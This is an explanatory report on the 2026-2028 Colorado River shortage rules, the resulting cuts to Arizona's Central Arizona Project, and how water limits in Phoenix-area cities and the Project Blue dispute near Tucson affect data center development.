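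| | Lake Powell (feet) | Lake Mead (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | 3,518 | 1,038 |
| Late November 2026, estimated from the reported rises | 3,541 | 1,042 |
| Level the new rules try to maintain | 3,510 | None |
| Projected level that triggers talks on further action | 3,500 | 1,010 |
| Minimum power pool, below which the dam generates no electricity | 3,490 | 950 |

The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs the dams, expects Lake Mead to lose its gains by March and to be at roughly 1,015 to 1,023 feet by next summer, 19 to 27 feet below its November level. Where the lake falls in that range depends on how much water the Bureau releases from Lake Powell. The range doesn't cover uncertainty in the coming winter's snowfall, so the true range is wider.

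The Bureau makes these projections every month in its 24-Month Study. The Bureau starts with the measured level of each reservoir at the end of the previous month. The National Weather Service's forecast center for the basin supplies the expected inflows, which account for Upper Basin water use. The Bureau then runs a computer model called RiverWare, which applies the operating rules month by month and calculates releases, storage and power generation.

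The "most probable" version uses a median inflow, which the actual inflow has an even chance of exceeding. Western Water's *Lake Powell faces low-elevation operations in 2027* (2026) explains that this version uses current forecasts for the first year and historical flows for the second. The Bureau also runs a dry case and a wet case several times a year. Its *Probable Minimum 24-Month Study* (2025) estimates about an 80% chance that a future level will fall between the levels projected in those two cases.

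The dry case from August 2026 put Lake Powell at 3,516 feet at the end of September, only 2 feet below the actual level. The storms then lifted the lake well above the dry-case path. The Bureau had projected 3,593 feet for the end of July 2025, but the lake was 38 feet lower, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *Dim View of Colorado River Too Optimistic*. One large miss is weak evidence of bias, since a fifth of outcomes should fall outside the Bureau's range. But the article also cites a 2022 study by Jian Wang's team at Utah State University, which found that past projections tended to be too optimistic. A water utility would be prudent to give the dry case more weight than the Bureau's percentages suggest.

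### Why Arizona's canal loses water first

An act of Congress in 1928 provided the basis for dividing the Lower Basin's 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year. California's share is 4.4 maf, Arizona's is 2.8 maf and Nevada's is 0.3 maf. The Supreme Court confirmed these shares in 1963, after California and Arizona had fought over them for more than a decade.

Most of Arizona's people lived far from the river, so the state then needed money from Congress to build the CAP. California's delegation could block the funding, so Arizona accepted a condition in the Colorado River Basin Project Act of 1968. When the Lower Basin has less than 7.5 maf to use, the CAP must give up water before California loses any of its 4.4 maf. Arizona farms and towns with older rights along the river also rank ahead of the CAP.

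The cities of central Arizona are therefore in much the same position as the factory in the earlier example of prior appropriation. Farms in California's Imperial Valley have a far more senior right and can keep irrigating after Phoenix's canal starts to run dry.

Under strict priority, a cut of 1.25 million acre-feet would fall almost entirely on the Central Arizona Project, but the three Lower Basin states negotiated a split in which California gives up water that the 1968 law would let it keep. California has its own reasons to help, because below 950 feet Lake Mead can release water only through its upper set of intakes, which would severely restrict deliveries to everyone downstream, including senior users.

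### The August 2026 decision

The old operating rules expired in 2026, and the seven states could not agree on new ones, so the Interior Department published its own on August 21. The Record of Decision sets the limits for 2027 through 2036, and the *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) give the details for the first two years. The guidelines apply from October 2026 at Lake Powell and from January 2027 at Lake Mead.

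The guidelines give priority to protecting Glen Canyon Dam. If Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet, water can leave only through pipes near the base of the dam. Engineers don't know whether these pipes can safely carry the river's whole flow for long periods. The department therefore aims to keep the lake at or above 3,510 feet, which leaves a 10-foot margin above the level it wants to protect, 3,500 feet.

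Each August, the Bureau chooses a starting release for the next water year from the projected level of Lake Powell on October 1.

| Projected level on October 1 | Starting release (maf) |
|---|---|
| 3,565 feet or higher | 8.23, 8.0 or 7.5 |
| 3,540 to 3,565 feet | 8.0, 7.5 or 7.0 |
| Below 3,540 feet | 7.0, or a decision in April between 6.0 and 7.0 |

In the upper two ranges, the Bureau adopts the largest release option that keeps Lake Powell above 3,510 feet. In any range, it can later reduce the release to 6.0 million acre-feet (maf). For 2027, the lake was in the lowest range, and the August projection showed that even a 7.0 maf release would take it below 3,510 feet. The Bureau therefore postponed choosing a release until April 2027.

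In April the Bureau will project the lake's level for March 2028. If a 7.0 maf release keeps the lake above 3,510 feet, the Bureau will release that amount. Otherwise it will calculate the shortfall and cover it with a smaller release and extra water from reservoirs upstream. It did both in 2026, when it cut the release from 7.48 to 6.0 maf and began sending up to 1 maf from Flaming Gorge Reservoir. The autumn storms make a 7.0 maf release more likely, but the winter's snow matters more.

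Less water leaving Lake Powell means less water entering Lake Mead, so the guidelines also cut what the Lower Basin can consume.

| State | Normal share (maf) | Annual cut (acre-feet) | Remaining (maf) | Cut as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.80 | 760,000 | 2.04 | 27% |
| California | 4.40 | 440,000 | 3.96 | 10% |
| Nevada | 0.30 | 50,000 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Total | 7.50 | 1,250,000 | 6.25 | 17% |

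Under the guidelines, water users in the three states are supposed to leave another 700,000 acre-feet in the system through voluntary agreements from 2026 through 2028, an average of about 233,000 acre-feet a year. The Arizona Municipal Water Users Association (AMWUA), which represents cities in the Phoenix area, wrote in *Colorado River's New Plan Buys Arizona Time, but It's Not a Solution* that Arizona and California each planned to contribute at least 300,000 acre-feet and Nevada 100,000. Mexico's reductions are separate and follow an agreement under the 1944 treaty.

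The total of 1.25 million acre-feet is firm, but the split between states could change. If the three states don't sign the agreements behind the split, the Interior Secretary will divide the same total under existing law, which favours California. Arizona's legislature has to approve the deal, according to Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026), and in August the governor's office had no date for the special session that approval would require.

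#### Whether the cuts are large enough

The cut is close to the 1.3 million acre-feet lost each year to evaporation and other causes at and below Lake Mead. The states' shares never accounted for these losses, so the cut mostly corrects an old error and does little to address the decline in the river's flow.

Lake Mead would still lose roughly 2.25 million acre-feet (maf) a year if Lake Powell released 6 maf, before counting any savings from Mexico or the voluntary agreements. Tributaries between the two lakes would add about 0.8 maf, bringing Lake Mead's inflow to 6.8 maf. Use and losses could total 9.05 maf: 6.25 maf for the three states, 1.5 maf for Mexico's full treaty share, and 1.3 maf in losses. With a 7 maf release, the lake would lose 1.25 maf. It held only about 7 maf in November.

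To stop the decline by cutting only the three states' water, the department would need a total cut of about 2.5 maf with the larger release or 3.5 maf with the smaller one. This helps explain why the ten-year framework allows Lower Basin shortages of up to 3 maf, though it doesn't commit the department to shortages that large. The framework also allows Lake Powell releases as low as 5 maf. According to Holland & Hart's *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026), the department adopted the 3 maf maximum but declined to say how the states would share the shortage. Without voluntary agreements, the cuts would follow existing law.

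The department could also act before 2029. It must consult the states and tribes about further measures if the most probable projection shows Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet within twelve months. The latest projections for next summer put the lake only 5 to 13 feet above that level.

Utilities have some water stored in Lake Mead from earlier conservation, but they could lose access to it when the lake is low, which is when they need it most. Under the proposed agreements, Arizona's users could withdraw up to 300,000 acre-feet of this water a year. If the lake starts a year between 1,000 and 1,025 feet, the department could reduce or refuse any withdrawal that would lower the lake below 1,000 feet. If it starts the year below 1,000 feet, nobody could withdraw any stored water.

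The department must start work on the next guidelines by October 2027 and plans to issue them in August 2028. A data center that breaks ground in Phoenix in 2027 would therefore operate almost entirely under rules that have not yet been written.

### Farms, tribes and cities on the canal

The CAP has its own order for cutting water deliveries in a shortage. It first cuts surplus water, which goes mostly to farms in central Arizona. It then cuts "non-Indian agricultural" water, an outdated name because tribes and cities now hold much of this water. The main city and industrial contracts come next, at the same rank as a group of tribal contracts. A small set of older rights are cut last.

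The table shows how two cuts would fall across this ranking. The first is Arizona's 760,000 acre-feet, and the second is the whole 1.25 maf, which is close to what the CAP could face if the three-state deal failed and the department applied strict priority. The contract amounts are rounded, and the surplus amount is set so that the first cut reduces city contracts by 20%, AMWUA's estimate. For simplicity, the table assumes that the CAP absorbs all of each cut and that cities and tribes lose equal percentages, although under the actual formula tribes lose slightly less at first.

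| Group, in the order they lose water | Normal year (acre-feet) | After a cut of 760,000 | After a cut of 1.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus water, mostly for farms | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-Indian agricultural contracts | 365,000 | 0 | 0 |
| City and industrial contracts | 639,000 | 512,000 | 193,000 |
| Tribal contracts of equal rank | 343,000 | 275,000 | 104,000 |
| Older rights | 68,000 | 68,000 | 68,000 |
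| Total | 1,615,000 | 855,000 | 365,000 |

The first 565,000 acre-feet of any cut comes from the bottom two groups. Arizona's mandatory cut in 2026 was 512,000 acre-feet, so it did not reduce the main city contracts. The new cut exceeds 565,000 acre-feet by 195,000, and cities and tribes must share the excess. A city with a main contract for 100,000 acre-feet would receive 80,000.

Past this point, each additional 98,000 acre-feet cut from Arizona's supply reduces deliveries to cities and tribes by another 10% of their contract amounts. Cities would lose 40% of their contracted water if Arizona's cut reached about 960,000 acre-feet. With a cut of 1.25 million acre-feet, the city in the example would receive 30,000 acre-feet. City deliveries would end at a cut of about 1.55 million acre-feet.

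A Lower Basin shortage of 3 maf, applied strictly by priority, would therefore empty the canal and still require more senior users to give up about 1.4 maf. But the department might not cut cities' water that much, since it has promised to consider public health and safety before imposing such cuts.

Based on the department's modelling, AMWUA expects cuts of at least 40% to the CAP at some point in the next decade, and it tells its members to prepare for the possibility of no deliveries. Those members stand to lose the most from the federal plan, so they have reason to stress the danger. But the Lake Mead budget also points to deeper cuts after 2028 unless the river recovers.

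Outcomes for individual cities will differ from the table because some also hold non-Indian agricultural contracts, which would deliver nothing in 2027, and others lease water from tribes. Tribes may recover up to a quarter of their losses from a new federal pool of water stored in Lake Mead. A smaller canal delivery doesn't necessarily mean less water at the tap. Phoenix, for example, also has local rivers and water stored underground.

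Refusing a data center would do little to close a gap this large. The city in the example loses 20,000 acre-feet in 2027. A 100 MW data center with full-time evaporative cooling would use 1,280 acre-feet a year, so turning one away would offset about 6% of the loss. Turning away a dry-cooled site would offset almost nothing. The shortage is still likely to make cities more reluctant to commit water to any large new customer, because they don't know how much they will receive in 2029.

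### The lawsuits and the Upper Basin's case

The federal rules require no cuts from the Upper Basin. The ten-year framework allows only for voluntary contributions of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year. The CAP called the result "disproportionate, unlawful, and intolerable" in a statement quoted by Axios. Nevada has since sued and Arizona has joined the suit, according to the Colorado River Research Group. The Central Arizona Water Conservation District, which runs the CAP, is waiting for the court's permission to take part.

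The main legal disagreement between the two basins is over a clause of the 1922 Compact that bars the Upper Basin states from depleting the flow at Lee Ferry below 75 maf over any ten consecutive years. The Lower Basin reads this as a duty to deliver an average of 7.5 maf a year. It also wants the Upper Basin to supply half of Mexico's water, which would raise the ten-year total to 82.5 maf.

The Upper Basin's argument depends on the word "cause". Its states consume little more than half of their 7.5 maf, so in their view any shortfall at Lee Ferry comes from drought and a warmer climate. They also argue that their farmers and cities already get less water in dry years. Many of them depend on streams with no large reservoir above them, and when there is too little snow, state officials cut off users with junior rights. The Lower Basin has been able to draw on Lake Mead.

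Both arguments have some merit. The Upper Basin has stayed within its share, and the Lower Basin consumed more than the system could sustain. But if the clause protects the Lower Basin only from excessive upstream use, it gives little protection in a long drought, when the Lower Basin most needs it.

The dispute was hypothetical while Lake Powell's releases were large. The lake released about 9 maf a year from 2017 to 2019 but only 6 maf in 2026, and its releases over the ten years to September 2026 total roughly 80 maf, already below 82.5 maf. If it releases 6 to 7 maf in both 2027 and 2028, the ten-year total will fall to between 74 and 76 maf as the 9 maf years drop out. Small inflows below the dam add perhaps 1 maf to these totals. The ten-year flow could therefore fall to the 75 maf limit by about September 2028, while the first set of federal guidelines is still in force.

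Under the 1968 law, the government adopted operating criteria with the objective of releasing at least 8.23 maf a year from Lake Powell. The Department of the Interior acknowledges this objective but argues that it may be impossible to meet while protecting Glen Canyon Dam with so little water in storage. A court could find that the department has given the dam too much weight at the Lower Basin's expense, but the physical problem of the outlet pipes would remain. Thompson (2026) reported in December, in *Colorado River Experts*, that six experts on the river had proposed a more radical solution that includes draining Lake Powell.

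A ruling for the Lower Basin on the Compact could raise the flow into Lake Mead by 0.5 to 1.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year, compared with releases of 6 to 7 maf. This could spare the cities served by the Central Arizona Project from the deepest cuts. With a natural flow of 10.3 maf, delivering 7.5 maf would leave 2.8 maf for the four Upper Basin states, about a third less than they use now. Denver and Salt Lake City both import water from the Colorado system under rights that mostly date from after the Compact, so the shortage would move to other cities that also host data centers.

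If the Upper Basin won, its four states would take the water they use now and Lake Mead would receive the rest, about 6 million acre-feet in years like the last seven. The Lower Basin would have to manage with that amount permanently, and the Central Arizona Project would lose water first.

A ruling on the Compact would not add water to the river or give the CAP priority over California. It could also take a long time. The case that settled the Lower Basin's shares began in 1952 and was not decided until 1963. A court could order temporary changes sooner. The states could also still settle, and their agreement could replace the federal guidelines before the end of 2028.

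## Metropolitan Phoenix

Phoenix gets about 40% of its water from the Colorado River, and those deliveries will shrink on January 1, 2027. The region also has the country's highest concentration of data centers outside Virginia, according to AZ Central's *Data centers are easy to love — or despise. Why they're so divisive* (2026). If water scarcity can stop a large data center market from growing, the effect should be visible in Phoenix.

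### The size of the market

The Arizona Republic's *Data centers guzzle Arizona's water and power. We calculated how much* (2026) provides the best count, identifying 71 operating or planned data center campuses in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix and most of its suburbs. The operating campuses have a combined capacity of at least 2.3 gigawatts (GW), and the planned ones would add at least 8.5 GW. For comparison, the region's two main utilities, Arizona Public Service (APS) and Salt River Project (SRP), delivered 8.5 and 8.3 GW to all their customers on a 118°F day in 2025.

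The Republic based its estimate on air-quality records. Data centers need air permits for their backup generators, and the size of the generators indicates how much power a campus can draw. This method works even for companies that disclose nothing, but it is inexact. Operators often install spare generators, which would inflate the estimate, while incomplete records would lower it. Capacity also differs from average electricity use, and some of the planned 8.5 GW may never be built.

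Cheap land, low power rates and a 2013 sales tax exemption drew the data center industry to the area. In 2026, Arizona paused some of its data center tax incentives for three years, according to Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch*. Developers still want far more electricity than the utilities have. APS, which supplies about 8.2 GW, had requests for up to 30 GW in its queue in early 2026, Deseret News reported.

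### How much water the data centers use

Water-use figures for individual campuses are scarce. Grist asked several large technology companies and developers in the region for site-level figures and received none. Most of the large companies report only a worldwide total.

Bluefield Research, a water market research firm, has given two very different estimates of water use by Arizona's data centers in 2025. Early that year it expected them to consume 2,777 acre-feet, less than a tenth of 1% of Arizona's water use, according to The Water Desk's *Data centers a small, but growing factor in Arizona's water budget*. A year later, The Arizona Republic reported Bluefield's 2025 figure as 10,200 acre-feet taken from local water systems.

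The difference between withdrawal and consumption is too small to explain this gap, since a site that evaporates three-quarters of its intake withdraws only a third more than it consumes. The higher figure may include water for generating electricity, since the Republic also describes its analysts' estimates as covering both cooling and power generation. Even on the higher estimate of 10,200 acre-feet, data centers take less than 0.4% of the state's water, if 2,777 acre-feet is less than 0.1%.

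The capacity count allows a rough check of the Bluefield estimates. If the 2.3 GW of operating campuses run at 60% of capacity on average, with a PUE of 1.2, the lower estimate implies a WUE of about 0.34 litres per kilowatt-hour and the higher one about 1.25. The lower figure would mean that most of the region's computing already uses dry or hybrid cooling, and the higher one that evaporative cooling is still dominant.

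City records fit the lower figure better, but they are not conclusive. Phoenix uses about as much water as it did 30 years ago. Non-residential customers used about 24% of the city's water in the latest figures Grist cites, up only two percentage points since 2021, and that increase includes water used by a large new chip factory complex. Grist also reports that industrial water use across the metropolitan area has been flat for several years. This is weaker evidence, because Arizona's statistics generally count businesses supplied by a city main as municipal users, and most data centers would fall into that category.

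### The 1980 groundwater law

For much of the twentieth century, Arizona's cities and farms pumped groundwater faster than rain and rivers replaced it. The Groundwater Management Act of 1980 set up Active Management Areas (AMAs) where the problem was worst, including one around Phoenix. Inside an AMA, pumping more than a small domestic well can supply requires a right or a permit, and nobody can irrigate land that wasn't already irrigated when the law took effect.

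A data center company in the Phoenix Active Management Area can still get groundwater by buying an existing right, applying for an industrial permit or becoming a customer of a city that pumps it. The state's conservation rules for industry are mild. They reduce waste at sites with cooling towers but don't stop a company from building the towers. A new user of more than 100 acre-feet a year has to submit a plan for using water efficiently, according to the Water Resources Research Center's *Rural Industrial Water Conservation and Reuse* (2026). Cooling plants above 1,000 tons, or about 3.5 megawatts of heat, must reuse their water until its mineral content reaches a set level.

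The law is much stricter about housing. Before selling lots in a new subdivision, a developer in an AMA must show an assured water supply, meaning enough water of adequate quality for 100 years. The developer can prove this for the subdivision alone or rely on a city or water company that the state has already approved for its whole service area. The rule protects home buyers, who can't easily check the water supply themselves. It doesn't apply directly to a company building a data center on a single large parcel, because the company sells no home lots.

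The state's 100-year water supply requirement can apply to data centers indirectly. Sarah Porter of Arizona State University's Kyl Center for Water Policy told Grist that state regulations prevent cities in the Phoenix area from taking on more development than they can supply with water for a century. When a city with an approved 100-year supply agrees to serve a data center, it must meet the new demand from the same supply that serves its homes. The lack of a direct requirement for data centers matters most on the edge of the metropolitan area, where a developer can drill its own wells.

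### The 2023 halt on subdivisions

In June 2023 Arizona published a groundwater model showing that the Phoenix area's aquifers could not meet all the projected demand over the next century, and it stopped approving new subdivisions that would depend on local groundwater. Builders could still go ahead with homes that already had approval and homes in cities with enough river water or other supplies. The halt therefore mainly affected fast-growing outer suburbs such as Buckeye, west of Phoenix.

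Developers could still build data centers there, even on land once planned for a suburb. In August 2024 the developer Tract bought 2,069 acres in Buckeye that an earlier owner had intended for more than 9,700 homes. Tract plans to prepare the site for as many as 40 data centers and to supply it from its own wells, The Water Desk reported. Homebuilders, who were subject to the halt, complained that the state was treating them unequally. Existing subdivisions that pump groundwater also have to pay to replace the water, while industrial sites like Tract's do not.

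A city planning document caps the site's groundwater use at 2,000 acre-feet a year. At a third of an acre-foot each, 9,700 homes would have used about 3,200. Buckeye's mayor told Grist that the campus would use less water than the homes it replaced, but put their number at around 2,000, which would have used only about 670 acre-feet. The comparison therefore depends on how many of the planned homes would have been built.

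The cap also largely determines the cooling system. Urban Renewal Atlas' *Maricopa West Valley* puts the campus at 1.8 GW. At a PUE of 1.2, that is 1.5 GW of computing, which would use about 19,200 acre-feet a year with full evaporation at a WUE of 1.8. The cap would cover 156 MW of computing cooled this way. Running the whole site on 2,000 acre-feet would require an average WUE below about 0.19, which means dry or hybrid cooling unless Tract brings in other water. Tract has promised to help buy supplies to make up for the groundwater it pumps, possibly including Colorado River water from other cities, which will be harder to find after January.

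Arizona has since made it easier to build homes. A 2025 law lets farmers in some areas give up irrigation rights in exchange for groundwater that housing developers can use. New rules also let a water company win approval for its service area if it brings in supplies besides local groundwater. Urban Renewal Atlas' *Tract (Buckeye) and Microsoft (Goodyear), Mexican-American* dates the end of the halt to November 2025, but in 2026 Grist still described Buckeye as closed to new development that relies on groundwater. The restrictions have probably eased only for particular suppliers and sites. Neither measure extended the 100-year test to data centers.

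### City limits on large users

In most of the metropolitan area, a data center's water supply depends more on city rules than on state law. Phoenix adopted its large-user ordinance in March 2024, with the thresholds of 250,000 and 500,000 gallons a day described earlier. It applies to new customers and to existing ones who request a meter large enough to take them past the lower threshold. Neighboring buildings under common control count as one facility, so a company can't avoid the rule by dividing a campus. The city can consider a project's economic benefits when it applies the 30% requirement for recycled or conserved water.

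Phoenix calculates daily water use as an annual average, which favours hybrid cooling. A site with 500 MW of computing and a WUE of 0.15 would average about 475,500 gallons a day, just under the upper threshold. It would have to submit a conservation plan but wouldn't need recycled water. The thresholds don't limit the site's use on the hottest day, when it could use around 5 million gallons.

Wilson notes that the city has also paused annexation, so a developer outside the boundary can't count on being annexed to get city water. A separate zoning change requires a special permit for each new data center. The permit process addresses power supply, fire risk and noise, and the City of Phoenix says it is "not banning data centers".

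Chandler's limit of 115 gallons a day per thousand square feet is a base allowance, and the city sets similar allowances for other building types. A business that wants more water must show that it will benefit the city in proportion to the extra amount, as AMWUA (2015) explained when Chandler introduced the policy.

City of Chandler's *Resolution No. 5959* (2025), which staff prepared for a council vote that November, includes a draft agreement with the operator Digital Realty. The agreement would let one existing data center use about 414,000 gallons a day, averaged over three years, compared with a base allowance of 63,080 gallons. The higher limit equals 464 acre-feet a year, enough for about 36 MW of computing with full evaporation at a WUE of 1.8. Chandler's base allowance is therefore negotiable when a company has something to offer.

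Mesa and Avondale also cap industrial water use, and companies that want more must acquire additional supplies. Large users, which Mesa won't name, have brought the city about 7,800 acre-feet this way, according to Grist. That amount, if available every year, would support roughly 600 MW of fully evaporative computing. Water is therefore for sale in the region to companies that can afford it. Water Education Foundation's *Data centers consume millions of gallons of Arizona water daily* reports that in 2021, before the current AI boom, Mesa approved an $800 million data center that would eventually use 1.75 million gallons a day, or 1,960 acre-feet a year.

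### Projects that changed and one that the council rejected

Google originally proposed evaporative cooling for its first Arizona data center, in Mesa, according to Kevin Thompson, a member of the state's utility commission. It kept the location but built the site with air-cooled chillers instead, accepting higher electricity demand. A Google executive told Axios that evaporative cooling in the desert "didn't align with our values". The data center opened in 2025 and is still expanding.

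CyrusOne runs eight data centers in Chandler that use no water for cooling. Together they use only 180,000 gallons a year, to control humidity. In KJZZ's *The Valley is a popular spot for data centers*, the journalist Brett Walton described this as an example of a company working within Chandler's limits. Microsoft has told Grist that any future data centers it builds in Arizona will also use no water for cooling.

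Chandler's council rejected one project 7–0 on December 11, 2025. Active Infrastructure, a New York developer, wanted to replace an empty office building with a data center of about 400,000 square feet and five other buildings. SRP had approved 150 MW of electricity for it. City emails obtained for Phoenix New Times' *Chandler data center project will use 'unknown' amount of water* show that the developer first asked for an average of 59,136 gallons of water a day for the data center. City staff told it to reduce this to 48,631 or apply for a larger allocation, which would take months.

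The lower figure is what Chandler's formula allows for a building of about 423,000 square feet, so it is a poor guide to the site's real needs. The agreement required a closed-loop system, and the developer said the site would use water only for things like toilets and sinks. The city's water manager expected the site to use far less than its allowance. Even the full allowance would have been 54 acre-feet a year, about as much as 160 homes use. The empty office building was already using 12 million gallons (37 acre-feet) a year because its owner had to keep the old cooling system running for insurance.

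The developer's first application estimated that the other five buildings would each use up to 52,752 gallons of water a day, or 96 million gallons a year in total. The final version listed their use as "unknown" because they had no tenants. Residents had some reason to distrust the promised savings, but they also objected to noise and rising electricity bills. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chandler City Council unanimously rejects proposed data center*, however, quotes the water manager calling the data center's allowance "a very normal amount" for its size. Before the vote, former senator Kyrsten Sinema angered many residents by warning the city that federal intervention might take the decision away from it.

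| Project | Effect of water scarcity or water rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Mesa | Air-cooled chillers replaced a proposed evaporative system | Redesigned |
| CyrusOne, Chandler | Cooling without water fits within the city's limits | Operating |
| Tract, Buckeye | A groundwater cap favours dry or hybrid cooling | Going ahead, with replacement water promised |
| Digital Realty, Chandler | An expansion needs the council to allocate extra water | Draft agreement in November 2025 |
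| Active Infrastructure, Chandler | The data center met the city's water limit | Stopped at this site, with water one of several objections |

Water was not a hard limit in any of these cases. The Chandler project comes closest, but the council rejected a design that needed almost no cooling water, and it isn't clear that spending any amount on water would have changed the vote. AZ Central reports that some developers are turning to Pinal County, between Phoenix and Tucson, and to Page, near Lake Powell. It doesn't attribute those choices to water, and crowded power grids and new city ordinances could explain them just as well.

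Amber Walsh, an analyst at Bluefield, told The Water Desk that companies generally choose a site first and then work out how to meet its water requirements. Some companies may have decided against applying because of Phoenix's water supply, but one utility has 30 GW of requests waiting, so the region is not short of applicants.

### How Phoenix plans to absorb the 2027 cuts

The Salt and Verde rivers supply about 58% of Phoenix's drinking water and wells supply 2%, according to the City of Phoenix's *Phoenix Prepared as Federal Framework Outlines Potential Cuts*. The Colorado River supplies the other 40% or so. If Phoenix loses 20% of its Colorado River water, the average cut to the main city contracts in 2027, its total supply falls by about 8%.

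The city has also stored about 700,000 acre-feet underground. The table shows how long this would last if Phoenix used nothing else to replace the lost river water, assuming the city needs about 300,000 acre-feet a year.

| Cut in Colorado River supply | Water lost each year (acre-feet) | Share of city supply | Years that stored water would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24,000 | 8% | 29 |
| 40% | 48,000 | 16% | 15 |
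| 100% | 120,000 | 40% | 6 |

These durations are optimistic, because Phoenix has only about 20 working wells and plans to add 10 over the next several years. Some of the stored water is near Tucson, more than 100 miles away. To use it, Phoenix would have to let Tucson pump that water and take part of Tucson's canal delivery in return. This exchange would fail in the worst case, because it needs water in the canal.

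Phoenix plans three plants that will purify wastewater to drinking standards and produce more than 50,000 acre-feet a year within a decade, which would be enough to offset the 40% cut shown in the table. The first plant, at Cave Creek Road, could start deliveries in early 2029. It may cost more than $359 million to build and $8.5 million a year to run, according to NPR's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up*. A larger plant shared with Mesa, Glendale and the private utility EPCOR could follow in 2033. The city may also help pay to enlarge Bartlett Reservoir on the Verde River.

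Customers will pay for most of this. Phoenix could declare a Stage 2 water warning by the end of 2026, which would allow drought surcharges. It has also added the cost of water purification to the impact fees that developers pay when they build, so a new data center would help pay for purification before it used any water. In Gilbert, a suburb that is losing 20% of its Colorado River allocation, water bills have roughly doubled since 2024, partly because the town had put off raising rates.

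Even much higher water prices would hardly affect a data center's budget. In January 2026, Governor Katie Hobbs proposed that data centers pay one cent a gallon, about what households pay. At that rate, a data center with a 100 MW computing load, cooled entirely by evaporation, would owe roughly $4.2 million a year for water. Its electricity would cost about $70 million a year, assuming 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.15.

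Smaller places have fewer options. The town of Cave Creek, north of Phoenix, gets about 95% of its water from the Colorado River and is arranging exchanges with nearby cities. A consultant to its water department told KJZZ that its alternatives would last five to eight years. Other suburbs are counting on the Arizona Water Banking Authority, a state body that has stored river water underground since the 1990s. The authority wanted to ration these reserves but agreed, for one year only, to replace all the water utilities lose to the cuts. A data center that depends on one of these suppliers faces more risk than one in Phoenix.

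If the canal ran dry, the emergency would affect the whole region, including Phoenix's data centers. Wilson's figures suggest the city could save water outdoors. Outdoor uses at single-family homes and on metered landscaping together take 41% of deliveries, about as much as the Colorado River supplies. Ending them would be drastic and unpopular, but Phoenix would have reasons to restrict lawns and pools before it cut off water to industry. It might also order large users to cut back, which would hurt data centers with evaporative cooling far more than dry-cooled ones.

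### A small user or one demand too many

Porter told Grist that there is "not a hair-on-fire context right now" over data centers and water. The Kyl Center's survey of the largest non-farm water users appears in the Morrison Institute's *From Copper, Cattle and Cotton to Chips and Cloud Computing* (2026). According to the Data Center Coalition's *Data Centers and Water Use*, an industry fact sheet, the survey ranks data centers below power plants, chip factories, sand and gravel mines, golf courses and beverage makers. Porter has criticized estimates by the investor group Ceres for leaving out comparisons with farming, which uses far more water than data centers even in the Phoenix area.

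One opponent, Sandy Bahr of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Phoenix New Times that Chandler was asking residents to conserve water while it considered a project that would create few jobs. The small share of state water that data centers use doesn't answer her objection, because every user except farming can point to a larger one. A city that is losing a fifth of its river water might reasonably refuse new demand that brings little local benefit. Phoenix's mayor, Kate Gallego, told AZ Central that demand for data centers is "far beyond what is a sustainable level of investment".

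Closing every data center in Arizona would offset only 2% to 8% of the roughly 127,000 acre-feet that cities and industrial users with canal contracts lose in 2027, depending on which Bluefield estimate is right.

The planned campuses could make data centers a major water user, depending on how they are cooled. At a PUE of 1.2, another 8.5 GW of capacity means about 7.1 GW of computing. Running continuously with fully evaporative cooling, at a WUE of 1.8, it would use about 91,000 acre-feet a year, or 70% of what the cities are losing. With hybrid cooling at 0.15 it would use 7,600, and with dry cooling almost none. Data centers will remain a minor user, as Porter describes them, only if cities keep steering developers away from evaporative cooling, as Mesa and Chandler have mostly done.

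Her own main worry is that a city that promises part of its 100-year supply to a data center can't later offer that water to an employer it would rather have. This is a good reason to allocate water according to what a site will actually use, since an unused allowance still ties up supply. The worry applies less to a dry-cooled campus, which competes with other employers mainly for electricity. Generating that electricity also takes water, however, and *Arizona data centers drive up water demand* (Hager, 2026) reports that the Phoenix area's data centers add to water demand mostly through electricity generation.

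## Project Blue near Tucson

Project Blue is a data center campus that the developer Beale Infrastructure is building on 290 acres just outside Tucson. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against the project, cutting off its planned water supply. Beale switched to a cooling system that evaporates no water and has since drilled two wells for the campus's other water needs.

### The original request

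Pima County owned the land, which is beside the county fairgrounds. On June 17, 2025, its Board of Supervisors rezoned the site for light industry, including data centers, and agreed to sell it to a Beale affiliate for $20.8 million. Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the city's utility, Tucson Water, would supply it.

The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* sets out the water plan. The first phase would use drinking water for cooling for less than two years while Beale Infrastructure built an 18-mile pipeline for reclaimed water. Beale would pay more than $100 million for the pipeline and related works, then hand them over to Tucson Water. The pipeline would also serve a second campus inside the city. Beale's *Project Blue* (2025), a presentation for a public meeting that August, lists the water volumes and the power the sites might need. The last column is a rough calculation assuming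 the sites run at full power with a PUE of 1.2.

| Stage | Reclaimed water (acre-feet a year) | Power (MW) | Implied WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main site, first phase | 440 | 250–350 | 0.21–0.30 |
| Main site, complete | 870 | 400–600 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Second site, complete | 1,040 | 500–700 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Both sites | 1,910 | 900–1,300 | 0.25–0.36 |

Cooling entirely by evaporation would use about 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, so Beale probably planned to use evaporation only in warm weather or to remove only part of the heat.

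Tucson had enough water for both sites, according to the city's own figures. The city used about 108,000 acre-feet a year, and the state had determined in 2014 that 182,852 were available. Nearly 73,000 would have been left over after serving Project Blue, although that calculation predates the 2027 Colorado River cuts. Customers also used only about 40% of the 32,000 acre-feet of reclaimed water available each year, and some of the rest flowed out of the region.

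Beale promised to be "net water positive", meaning it would replace at least as much water as the sites consumed. It could fund projects itself or pay the city about $750 for each acre-foot used. The charge for both sites would have been roughly $1.4 million a year, a tiny expense for a project whose first phase would cost $3.6 billion. But the council had not yet decided which projects would count as replacement. Suggestions included leak repairs, new plumbing fixtures and the purchase of credits for water stored underground, although buying existing credits would transfer ownership of water without adding to the supply.

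### What the council's vote could and couldn't stop

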